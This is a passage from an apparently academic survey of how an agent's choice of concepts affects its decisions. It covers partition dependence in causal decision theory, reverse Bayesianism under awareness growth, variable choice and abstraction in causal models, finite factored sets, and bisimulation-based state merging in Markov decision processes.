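The probability of each K is not conditional on the act, because the act can't influence which K is true. If the two hypotheses are "ill" and "healthy", drinking tea has an expected utility of 1 − 5 = −4 and not drinking it has an expected utility of −5, so the agent drinks the tea.

This formula gives the wrong result when the act influences which cell occurs. Suppose a farmer has a crop worth 10, and spraying it costs 1 and reduces the chance that it rots from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. If the cells are "survives" and "rots", and the farmer gives "survives" the same probability p whether or not the crop is sprayed, then spraying is worth 10p − 1 and not spraying is worth 10p, so the farmer never sprays, however effective the spray is.

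The right cells describe how the crop depends on the spray. Assume that spraying never causes rot. Then the crop rots either way with probability 0.1, rots only if unsprayed with probability 0.7, and survives either way with probability 0.2. Spraying is now worth

0.1 × (−1) + 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 8,

and not spraying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. As *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes, the theories of Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel need a rule for which partitions are adequate, but James Joyce's causal theory gives the same result for every partition.

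Joyce's version, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), replaces Jeffrey's P(S|A) with P(S\A), the probability that S would be the case if the agent did A. One way to calculate it is

P(S\A) = Σ P(K) · P(S|K and A).

The farmer's crop then has a 0.9 probability of surviving if sprayed and 0.2 if not. If the farmer goes back to the cells "survives" and "rots", the expected utilities are again 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 for spraying and 2 for not spraying. For the tea drinker, P(ill\tea) is 0.5. For any fixed act, the numbers P(S\A) are ordinary probabilities, so the proof for Jeffrey's formula also applies here, provided the agent uses the same probabilities to average within each cell.

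Joyce's agent can therefore divide the outcomes however it likes when it adds them up. But to calculate P(S\A), it still needs to know what its acts influence. If it gets this wrong, it will get the same wrong answer under every partition.

### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

So far, the agent's cells have covered every possibility, even if some cells lumped many cases together. But sometimes an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, which is different from having given it probability 0. Schipper (2025) writes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an agent that gives an event probability 0 would be willing to bet all its wealth against it, while an agent that is unaware of the event has no opinion about the event or its negation. The usual rule for learning doesn't help here, because it can rule possibilities out but can't add them.

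In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that when an agent becomes aware of a new event, the ratios between the probabilities of its old events should stay the same. For example, if two events had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a newly discovered event gets 0.1, the old events go to 0.54 and 0.36. The rule is named for reversing ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes some events and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

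In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to the new act's consequence. This is a refinement, and the old events keep their probabilities. If the agent instead discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. This expands the list of possibilities, and only the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay the same. Karni and Vierø's rule also differs from Ahn and Ergin's theory, in which the parts of an event can have a larger or smaller total probability than the event had before the split.

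The rule preserves less of the agent's behavior than its probabilities might suggest. An act worth 10 in the event with probability 0.6 and 5 in the event with probability 0.4 has an expected utility of 8. After the discovery, its expected utility is

0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × 5 + 0.1v = 7.2 + 0.1v,

where v is the act's value in the new event. If v is below 3, the agent now prefers a sure 7.5. Two acts keep their old ranking if they have the same value in the new event, but otherwise the ranking can change, and neither the 0.1 nor v comes from the agent's old beliefs.

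An agent could prepare for this by reserving some weight for surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that suspects its causal model of being incomplete. The value of an action a is

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value under the current model),

where v* is the value that the agent attaches to unknown outcomes and ξ(a) is how much weight it gives them for that action. Suppose v* is −10 and an untried action is worth 8 according to the model. If ξ is 0.1, the agent values it at 6.2 and chooses a familiar action worth 7, for which ξ is 0. With v* = 10 it would try the new action. A cautious agent and a curious one can thus have the same model and act differently.

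Several extensions cover cases that the original rule leaves out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new consequence to rule out some states that the agent had considered possible. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers cases where someone else may decide what an agent becomes aware of. For example, an insurer that mentions laminotomies to the insurance customer may have a reason for doing so. The paper therefore applies the ratio rule only to types of opponent that the better-informed agent can't rule out.

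### Counterexamples to the ratio rule

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had never occurred to you. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

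Their other main example concerns a refinement, where the rule seems safest. You think that tonight's movie, in French or German, is either a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and therefore expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. To put numbers on it, suppose you began with 0.5 for a thriller and now give easy language 0.8. If the probability of a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, it becomes

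0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A faithful translation could have kept the thriller at 0.5, but Steele and Stefánsson deny that a rational agent has to keep it there.

A defender could say that you were reasoning sloppily, because you knew all along that the owner was simple-minded. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you lacked the idea that connects the owner to the genre, and that gaining such an idea is what growing awareness means. A defender could also divide the change into two steps, in which you first become aware of the language levels while keeping your old ratios, and then learn something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps that could justify the second.

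They also reject the defense that "thriller" expresses a different proposition before and after the discovery. That defense would make the rule immune to counterexamples but remove much of its point, because if old concepts can change their identity whenever the agent's awareness grows, there may be no old probabilities left to preserve. The objection seems right here, at least for an agent whose goal depends on the movie being a thriller, because noticing that thrillers differ in language does not change what counts as a thriller.

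Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* compares two cases with the same form. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair British coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, then find out some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in both cases.

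| Shower / coin | Before | Shower, after | Coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord / heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob / lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant / Stonehenge | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any tenant / tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

It seems right to keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob in the shower case, and we should keep the ratio between heads and tails in the coin case. The old probabilities and the logical relations between events are the same in both cases, so no rule that considers only these can give both answers. If we apply the original rule to all the old events, Bob must remain exactly as probable as "any tenant", so the other tenant gets probability 0. Steele and Stefánsson propose keeping a ratio only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Their version works in the shower case but, according to Mahtani, lowers the probability of heads to 0.4 in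 the coin case.

The ratio rule's result also depends on the agent's basic concepts. An agent whose basic concepts are "landlord" and "Bob" treats the other tenant as an addition to its list and lowers the landlord's probability from 0.5 to 0.4. An agent whose basic concepts are "landlord" and "tenant" treats the other tenant as a refinement of "tenant" and keeps the landlord's probability at 0.5. The two agents had the same probabilities for every event until they thought of the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson accept this kind of dependence as a deep feature of their model, since an agent's basic propositions determine which possibilities it is aware of.

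Mahtani's explanation is that you had an attitude toward the new possibility before it occurred to you. Suppose you learned for certain that another tenant was singing. You would be only mildly surprised if this were your first visit and the flat looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and his landlord were close friends whose flat you knew well. The possibility had not occurred to you in either case, so something other than your conscious beliefs must explain the difference. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates revising the list of possibilities from assigning probabilities to them, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule such as Karni and Vierø's.

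Even if the ratio rule is right for a given prior, doubt about the prior can undermine it. In Schipper's model, the agent considers several priors and acts on the one it finds most probable. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to a prior on which some event has probability 1/2, and 10 per cent to a prior on which the event has probability 2/3. After a refinement, there may be ten ways to extend the first prior, each with weight 9 per cent, and only one way to extend the second, with weight 10 per cent. The agent now acts on the second prior, and its probability for the event jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. Schipper shows that an arbitrarily small doubt is enough to cause such a jump. The jump occurs because the agent acts only on the most probable prior, and which prior that is depends on how finely the agent divides them. If the agent averaged over the priors, its probability for the event would be about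 0.52 both before and after the refinement.

Another approach is to give the agent a *catch-all*, an event that covers everything it hasn't thought of. In one of Schipper's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn. It gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4, and "a new color" 1/4. When it finds a green ball, it divides the probability of "a new color" between green and the colors it still hasn't seen. Red and blue can keep their probabilities, and the discovery just refines the catch-all.

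Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all, since it would need to grasp the full set of possibilities minus the ones it knows. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) that there is no good reason to reject catch-alls and that all growth in awareness is learning to distinguish possibilities more finely. In *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024), de Canson adds that tying the set of possibilities to what the agent is aware of, as Steele and Stefánsson do, leads to insurmountable difficulties.

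A catch-all would also distinguish Mahtani's two cases from the start. In the flat, the agent would reserve 0.2 for "someone else", leaving 0.4 each for Bob and the landlord. With the coin, it would reserve 0.2 for "tails with another picture", leaving heads at 0.5. Neither discovery then changes the old probabilities. But the agent has to decide in advance where surprises will come from and how good or bad they are likely to be, without being able to describe them.

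## Causal predictions under a new choice of variables

Causal decision theory requires an agent to know what its acts influence. An agent can represent this knowledge in a causal model, which lists some variables and gives each a *structural equation*, a rule that determines the variable's value from its causes and some random noise. The rule holds regardless of how the causes got their values. An *intervention* on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

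*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Each of these three has an even chance, so the probability that the room is light is 7/8. If the agent removes one bulb, the probability falls to 3/4, and if it removes both, to 1/2.

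A causal model gives a separate set of probabilities for each intervention. An agent that redefines its variables has to pass the invariance test for each set. Its predictions can pass when it only observes and still fail when it intervenes.

### One room, two causal models

Let X be how far a heater's dial is above its usual setting, and Y how many degrees the room is above its usual temperature. Suppose that

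X = E1 and Y = 2X + E2,

where E1 and E2 are independent noise terms with a mean of zero. We now recode the room with U = Y and V = Y − 2X. V is the background warmth, the part of the temperature that the heater doesn't account for. Substituting gives

V = E2 and U = V + 2E1.

If we treat these as structural equations too, we have a second causal model, in which V influences U. We can translate back using X = (U − V)/2 and Y = U. Both models give the same joint distribution, so an agent that only watches the room will never find evidence for one over the other.

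Suppose the agent now sets the temperature to 4 degrees above usual. In the X–Y model, this replaces the equation for Y and leaves X = E1, so the mean of X stays at 0. In the U–V model, it replaces the equation for U and leaves V = E2. Translated back, X is (4 − E2)/2, which has a mean of 2. (An agent that merely notices a temperature of 4 gets a third answer. If both noise terms are normally distributed with a variance of 1, it expects X to be 1.6.)

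The two models give different predictions because "set the temperature to 4" describes a different action in each. In the X–Y model, it means changing the background warmth while the dial stays fixed, whereas in the U–V model it means changing the dial while the background warmth stays fixed.

| Action | In terms of X and Y | In terms of U and V | Mean of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a second heater until the room is at 4 | Set Y to 4 | Set V to 4 − 2E1 | 0 |
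| Turn the dial until the room is at 4 | Set X to (4 − E2)/2 | Set U to 4 | 2 |

Once the agent specifies the action, both models give the same prediction. However, an action that sets a variable to a constant in one vocabulary may have to set a variable to a value that varies in the other. For example, turning the dial until the room reaches 4 degrees means choosing X according to how warm the room would otherwise have been.

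Confusing the two actions can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose each step on the dial costs 1 and the warmer room is worth 1.5. An agent that plans to turn the dial but looks up "set Y to 4" in the X–Y model expects to gain 1.5 with no heating cost. On average, it will pay 2 for heating and have a net loss of 0.5.

### Whether one set of variables is the right one

In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles that stay where they are on a line unless something moves them. Their positions, P1 and P2, are independent. We can also describe the positions by C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one position is an intervention on both new variables. Conversely, setting C to 4 while leaving D at 8 moves both particles,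 the first from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4.

Spirtes grants the intuition that only P1 and P2 are real variables, but doubts that it helps in most sciences. The intuition comes from the particles being in different places. To change C without changing D, something would have to move both particles at once by coordinated amounts, and no mechanism could do this reliably without a signal faster than light. But inflation and gross domestic product, for example, don't occupy separate regions of space. And when someone passes a law or administers a drug, nobody usually knows in advance which single variable the action sets, if there is one.

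The choice of variables also affects what an agent can learn from data. Methods for discovering causes usually assume that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they share no cause. P1 and P2 satisfy this assumption, but C and D violate it because their correlation is 0.8 even though neither influences the other. According to Spirtes, P1 and P2 are not hidden common causes of C and D, since C and D only redescribe the same positions at the same moment. An agent that started with C and D would look for a hidden cause that doesn't exist. If one of the original variables influences the other, the same recoding can also produce a loop in which each new variable influences the other. When Spirtes wrote, no method was known to be reliable for models with both loops and correlated noise.

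*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. The paper, whose title refers to Goodman's puzzle, examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing between sets of variables. Simplicity favors P1 and P2 over C and D because the positions are uncorrelated. It doesn't decide the heater case, because each model has two variables, one influence and two independent noise terms. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward 2015) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing.

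Even without any mixing of variables, adding one can change which causes count as direct. If x influences z only through y, then x is a direct cause of z in a model without y and an indirect cause in a model with it. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, constructs a more surprising case with two hidden variables, u and v. When u is 1 and the agent holds y at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of z from 0.8 to 0.65 if v is 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if v is 0. Since v is 1 with probability 0.4, the average is

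0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8,

and the effect cancels out. No experiment that sets any of x, y and z can distinguish this system from one in which x has no direct influence on z at all. An agent that later adds u and v to its vocabulary has to revise its list of direct causes, but its predictions about such experiments stay the same. For an agent that cares about outcomes, this kind of revision does no harm.

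### Targets that an agent can reach in several ways

In the lamp and door example, the agent can likewise make M ("the lamp is on if and only if the door is open") true by moving the door to match the lamp, which leaves the probability that the lamp is on at 0.8, or by switching the lamp to match the door, which lowers it to 0.6. An agent that describes the room with L and M will take "set M" to mean moving the door, because it holds L fixed. An agent that uses D and M will take it to mean switching the lamp. An agent whose only variable is M has no basis for choosing between the two, as Spirtes points out for a pair of binary variables like these.

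Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Their main example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, a cause of heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The numbers in the table are probabilities of disease. Cases A and B are hypothetical worlds, and "disease 1" is another illness, caused by HDL, that has the same probabilities in both.

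| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, case A | Heart disease, case B | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In case A, bringing a patient's total cholesterol to medium leads to heart disease with probability 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which type is high. The population average is about 0.48, so reaching the same total can make patients much better or much worse off. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If every patient took a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL, the measured probability would be 0.1, and doctors couldn't tell from the results that a drug reaching the same total by raising LDL and lowering HDL would be harmful. Rubenstein and colleagues trace a real dispute to this problem. Some diet experiments found that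 raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

An honest agent that knows only total cholesterol can report the whole range of possible effects or say that it can't tell. It could also assign probabilities to the ways of reaching the target, but these probabilities would be beliefs about how people carry out the intervention, not about cholesterol.

In case B, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and its probability is 0.3 however the total is set to medium. An agent that cares only about heart disease can safely use total cholesterol as a variable. It still can't predict disease 1, which has a probability of 0.2 or 0.9 depending on how the total is set to medium. So whether a concept is good enough for planning depends on which outcomes the agent values. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) distinguishes several types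 of ambiguous intervention and explains what they imply for the choice of variables.

An agent may not know that one of its variables has hidden parts. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows how this can mislead the agent and how it might discover the problem. Suppose the agent observes total cholesterol, but not its parts, HDL and LDL. It also observes disease 1, which HDL causes, and disease 2, which LDL causes. The two diseases are independent because HDL and LDL are, but they are related among patients with the same total cholesterol. If a patient's total has risen and disease 1 is absent, the rise probably came from LDL, so disease 2 is more likely. Standard search methods infer from this pattern that the diseases cause cholesterol. An agent that believed this would expect changes in cholesterol to have no effect on either disease.

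Casini and colleagues address this by breaking the data down into independent shocks, the sources of noise behind the variables. If cholesterol were a genuine effect of the two diseases, it would normally have a shock of its own that affected neither of them. But if it is just the sum of HDL and LDL, every shock that affects it also affects one of the diseases. They prove that, given standard assumptions about how causes relate to probabilities, the middle variable is ill-defined if the pattern of dependence described above appears and the variable has no shock of its own.

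The method works only if the agent observes the right variables. Suppose it records dairy consumption, which raises LDL, instead of disease 2. Changes in LDL from other causes then affect cholesterol but neither of the other observed variables, so cholesterol has a shock of its own and the test no longer applies. Casini and colleagues offer weaker conditions for such cases, which narrow down the possibilities. The usual technique for finding the shocks also requires noise that isn't normally distributed.

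### When intervening and translating can trade places

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general condition for two causal models to agree. Let τ be a map from the states of a detailed model to the states of a simpler one, and let ω be a map from the detailed model's interventions to the simpler model's. The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

τ(P^i) = Q^ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. Here P^i is the detailed model's distribution after intervention i, and Q^ω(i) is the simpler model's distribution after the matching intervention. In words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. An agent that wants to know how heating a gas affects its temperature and pressure could calculate the motion of every molecule and then translate, or it could reason about temperature and pressure from the start.

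Two further conditions apply to ω. Every intervention in the simpler model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that the agent could carry it out. If one detailed intervention adds further settings to another, their counterparts in the simpler model must be related in the same way. Renaming the variables always gives an exact transformation, and so does applying several exact transformations in sequence.

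Total cholesterol fails in case A because two interventions that give different probabilities of heart disease in the detailed model both become "set total cholesterol to medium", which can have only one probability. In case B, a model with just total cholesterol and heart disease passes if every allowed intervention sets both HDL and LDL, but adding disease 1 to the model makes it fail.

The heater's two models pass only if the agent does nothing or sets both variables to constants. Setting X and Y to x and y is the same as setting U and V to y and y − 2x. When the agent sets Y alone, V becomes 4 − 2E1, and no intervention that sets U or V to a constant reproduces this. To reproduce it, the agent would have to allow settings that depend on other quantities, as in the table of actions above.

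In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that this condition is far too lenient. One reason is that certain probabilities can hide a causal influence. For example, a staircase light might be on only when its upstairs and downstairs switches are in different positions. If the upstairs switch is up half the time, the light is on half the time, however the downstairs switch is set. A model in which the downstairs switch isn't connected to the light gives the same probabilities under every intervention on that switch, so it is an exact transformation. But if the upstairs switch is up 90 per cent of the time, moving the downstairs switch from down to up changes the probability that the light is on from 0.9 to 0.1. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the simpler model omits a causal relationship but the transformation is still exact.

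Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the noise. They also object that an agent can choose ω separately from τ and use it to hide differences between interventions, so in their stricter definitions τ determines which interventions correspond. The definition they expect to be most useful divides the detailed variables into groups and turns each group into one new variable.

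An example with 99 voters and two advertisements illustrates grouping. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and has a variable for the number of votes in each group. Both models make the same predictions about what happens when the campaign runs either advertisement. If someone could also fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear what value to give that group's total, because the other 32 votes could still vary.

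The heater's variables fail this stricter test in both directions, since V mixes X and Y, and X mixes U and V. The test identifies a safer class of redefinitions, those that never use one old variable in two new ones, but it doesn't determine which model to use. Halpern and Koller similarly found that translations that work within each group of concepts preserve default independence.

Other formal treatments keep the basic requirement. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities instead of equations and uses one map where Rubenstein and colleagues need two. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) compares the definitions, and its basic case is one in which the simpler model allows every intervention on its variables.

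All of these tests compare one model with another. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of Rubenstein and colleagues' work, notes that this could lead to a regress. Matching a more detailed model is worth little if that model is bad, so the detailed model needs checking too. The explanation suggests that the regress ends with models we already trust, such as those of physics. But even a trusted model helps an agent only if the agent knows which of its actions carry out which interventions.

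### Which action counts as which intervention

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily an agent can make this connection circular. They imagine Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, talking to Sofia, who believes that A causes B. Sofia predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one leaves the distribution of A unchanged, and she declares her prediction confirmed.

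Sofia's prediction that A's distribution won't change could not have been wrong, because she counts an action as setting only B only when it leaves that distribution unchanged. Someone who believed that B causes A could protect their prediction in the same way. With Omar's data, that person would expect A to average 2.5 after an intervention on B, and would dismiss Omar's final action as an intervention on both A and B.

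Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Under the seemingly natural rule, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes only how that variable depends on its causes. Every causal model that fits the passive observations is then automatically right about interventions too, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that no rule can avoid this circularity while satisfying four intuitive requirements, and they examine five rules that avoid it but may violate some of those requirements.

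One way to avoid the problem in the heater example is to decide in advance that adjusting the second heater counts as setting Y. The prediction that the dial will stay where it is can then be false, for instance if a thermostat turns the dial down when the room warms up.

An agent could also do without interventions and keep a separate probability distribution for each action it has tried. Its predictions would be invariant if it translated each distribution into the new variables, but it would have no prediction for an action it hasn't tried. An agent can predict the effects of new actions from those of old ones by assuming that an action changes one variable and leaves the equations for the others unchanged, but this assumption depends on the choice of variables.

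### Order without a list of variables

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of states and considers every way of dividing it, whereas most methods of causal discovery start with a list of variables and infer how they influence each other. Each variable is a partition of the states. A *factored set* is a set of states together with some partitions, called factors, such that choosing one cell from each factor always leaves exactly one state. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

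Suppose a lamp can be on (L) or off, and a door can be open (D) or closed. An agent's basic concepts are L and M, where M is true when L and D are both true or both false. The agent has the correct probabilities for the four states. L and M are correlated, and the agent can't tell from this pair alone which comes first. But it also considers the other partitions of the states, including "L if and only if M", which is equivalent to D, and finds that L and D are independent.

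Suppose we take this independence as a sign that L and D have no factors in common. M and D together determine L, so every factor in L's history is in the history of M or of D. Since L and D share no factors, all of L's must be in M's history. By the same argument, all of D's factors are in M's history. D's history isn't empty, because the door can be open or closed, so M's history contains all of L's factors plus at least one of D's. The lamp therefore comes before M. An agent that started with L and D, or with D and M, would reach the same conclusion, because it would consider the same partitions.

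The result depends on having the right probabilities for the states. The rebuilt table for the room treats L and M as independent, so an agent that used it would conclude that the door comes after the lamp and M.

The method also assumes that independence is never a coincidence. If the door were open exactly half the time, L would be independent of both D and M. Independence from D implies that L's history is part of M's, while independence from M implies that the two histories don't overlap. Both can be true only if L never varies. Since L does vary, no factored set fits, and the agent would have to treat one of the independences as a coincidence. It also matters that the variables are finite. Spirtes notes that two binary variables can be recoded in only a finite number of ways, so an independence among them is informative, whereas normally distributed variables in a linear system have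 infinitely many independent recodings.

Finally, the agent has to know how to tell the states apart, and the order it infers does not by itself predict what its actions will do. If it knows that the lamp and the door both come before M, it can infer that it has to change one of them to make M true. It still has to find out whether the button in front of it controls the lamp or the door.

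## Merging states without changing their value

An agent that knows what its buttons do may still have a world-model too large to plan with. It can shrink the model by treating several states as one, but it needs to know which differences between states it can ignore without changing the value of its choices.

Researchers usually study this question in a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(u|s, a) that this leads to state u. These depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under the best policy, the values satisfy

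V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(u|s, a) V(u)],

where the sum runs over the states u.

Suppose a robot rides a faulty elevator between a lobby, a floor with red walls and a floor with blue walls. It earns 1 whenever the elevator opens at the lobby. From either colored floor, both buttons take it to the lobby. In the lobby, the buttons work as follows. (The numbers come from an example in Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.)

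| Button pressed in the lobby | Lobby again | Red floor | Blue floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a discount of 0.9, the robot should always press A. The lobby is then worth about 7.06 and each colored floor about 7.35.

### The test for merging

A division of the states into classes is a *bisimulation* if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

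r(s, a) = r(t, a), and P(C|s, a) = P(C|t, a) for every class C.

Here P(C|s, a) is the total probability of moving to any state in C. The colored floors can be merged because pressing either button on either floor earns 1 and leads to the lobby. The lobby can't be merged with them because pressing A there earns only 0.6 on average. With a bisimulation, as with an exact transformation of a causal model, acting and then merging gives the same result as merging and then acting.

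To prove that merging leaves the optimal values unchanged, we can follow the usual method of calculating them. It starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(u|s, a) Vₙ(u)].

These numbers converge to the optimal values. At the start, all states in a class have the same value. If this is still true after n steps, we can write Vₙ(C) for the value shared by the states in C, and

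Σ P(u|s, a) Vₙ(u) = Σ P(C|s, a) Vₙ(C).

The two conditions make the right side and the reward the same for every state in a class, so those states also have equal values after n + 1 steps. An agent that uses the merged model does the same calculation with one line per class. It gets the same numbers at every step, so it finds the same optimal values and best actions.

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding the classes. It starts with a rough division, such as one that separates states only by their rewards, and splits any class whose members have different chances of entering some other class. When nothing is left to split, the result is the coarsest safe division that keeps apart all the states the starting one separated. This gives the agent one of Savage's small worlds with a guarantee that the coarse values are right. The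 test also works for two whole models, so it can compare an old ontology with a new one. According to *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), two models are bisimilar if merging states within each leaves two models that match one for one.

### A ladder of weaker conditions

An agent can merge more states if it preserves less information about them. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks five conditions for merging states from strictest to weakest, and bisimulation is the strictest.

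Three bridges illustrate how the conditions differ. On each, the agent can walk straight or swerve. Walking straight earns 10 on bridges 1 and 2, but only 2 on bridge 3. Swerving earns 0 on bridges 1 and 3, which have railings, and −100 on bridge 2, which has none. Each row of the table includes a pair of states that the agent can merge under that row's condition but not under the condition in the row above.

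| What merged states must share | States the agent can now merge | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of entering each class | The red floor and the blue floor | The probability of every event the agent can still express |
| The value of each action under every policy | A state that leads to a sure 5, and one that leads to 10 or 0 with even chances | The expected utility of every policy |
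| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterward | The paths to bridges 1 and 2 | The expected utility of each action, barring later mistakes |
| The best action and its value | Bridges 1 and 2 | The best action and what it is worth |
| The best action | Bridges 1 and 3 | The best action in the merged states |

Bisimulation passes the strict version of the invariance test for every event that can be expressed in the coarse vocabulary. For example, "the elevator is on a colored floor in two steps" keeps its probability, but "the elevator is on the blue floor" can no longer be expressed.

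The version of the test that covers only valued outcomes falls between the first two rows. Suppose one state leads to a sure 5 and another to an even chance of 10 or 0. They have the same expected value but different outcome probabilities. An agent with Buchak's risk-weighted utility that squares the probabilities of improvements values the first at 5 and the second at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so it shouldn't merge them. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a condition that would protect this agent from such mergers. Under a given policy, merged states must give every possible total of future rewards the same probability. The paper proves that the coarsest bisimulation meets this condition for any policy that treats merged states alike.

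The weakest version of the test, in the last row, guarantees the same choice of action only in the merged states. Suppose the agent is at a fork where one path leads to bridge 1 and the other to bridge 3. After merging the bridges, it thinks that both paths lead to the same place, so it may walk to the prize of 2 instead of the prize of 10. It will still correctly cross whichever bridge it reaches.

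The last three conditions are also harder to check in practice, because they refer to the optimal values or actions, which the agent usually doesn't know until it has solved the problem it wanted to simplify. Checking for bisimulation requires only the rewards and the transition probabilities. The weaker conditions are more useful when someone already has a policy and wants a shorter description of the states it distinguishes. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents built on language models, keeping the agent's policy fixed and searching only for a good way to merge states.

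### States that are almost alike

Bisimulation requires exact equality, but agents usually have only estimates of the probabilities. A tiny change in one estimate can separate two states that the agent could merge before (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*). Exact merging is also of no use where no two situations are exactly alike (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*).

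Suppose the agent can attempt a task from either of two states. Success earns 1 and ends the task, while failure leaves the agent where it was. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the discount is 0.9, then V = p + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives

V = p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

Success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 give values of about 0.976 and 0.959. If the agent merges the two states and uses their average success rate of 0.75, it gets a value of 0.968, which is within 0.01 of both.

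Even so, merging the states may change the agent's choice. If it can give up the task for a guaranteed 0.97, it should keep trying in the first state and give up in the second, but with the merged model it gives up in both. The agent then fails even the weakest version of the invariance test, although it loses less than 0.006.

The merged state also stops behaving like a state in a Markov decision process. If the agent is equally likely to be in either original state, its chance of success is 0.75. After one failure, it is in the worse state with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so its chance of success falls to 0.74. The next result therefore depends on the history as well as the merged state. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that an agent can sometimes ignore this dependence and still act nearly optimally.

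To bound the error in general, Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. With rewards between 0 and 1, and one natural choice of weights, it is

d(s, t) = max over a of [(1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ K(s, t, a)].

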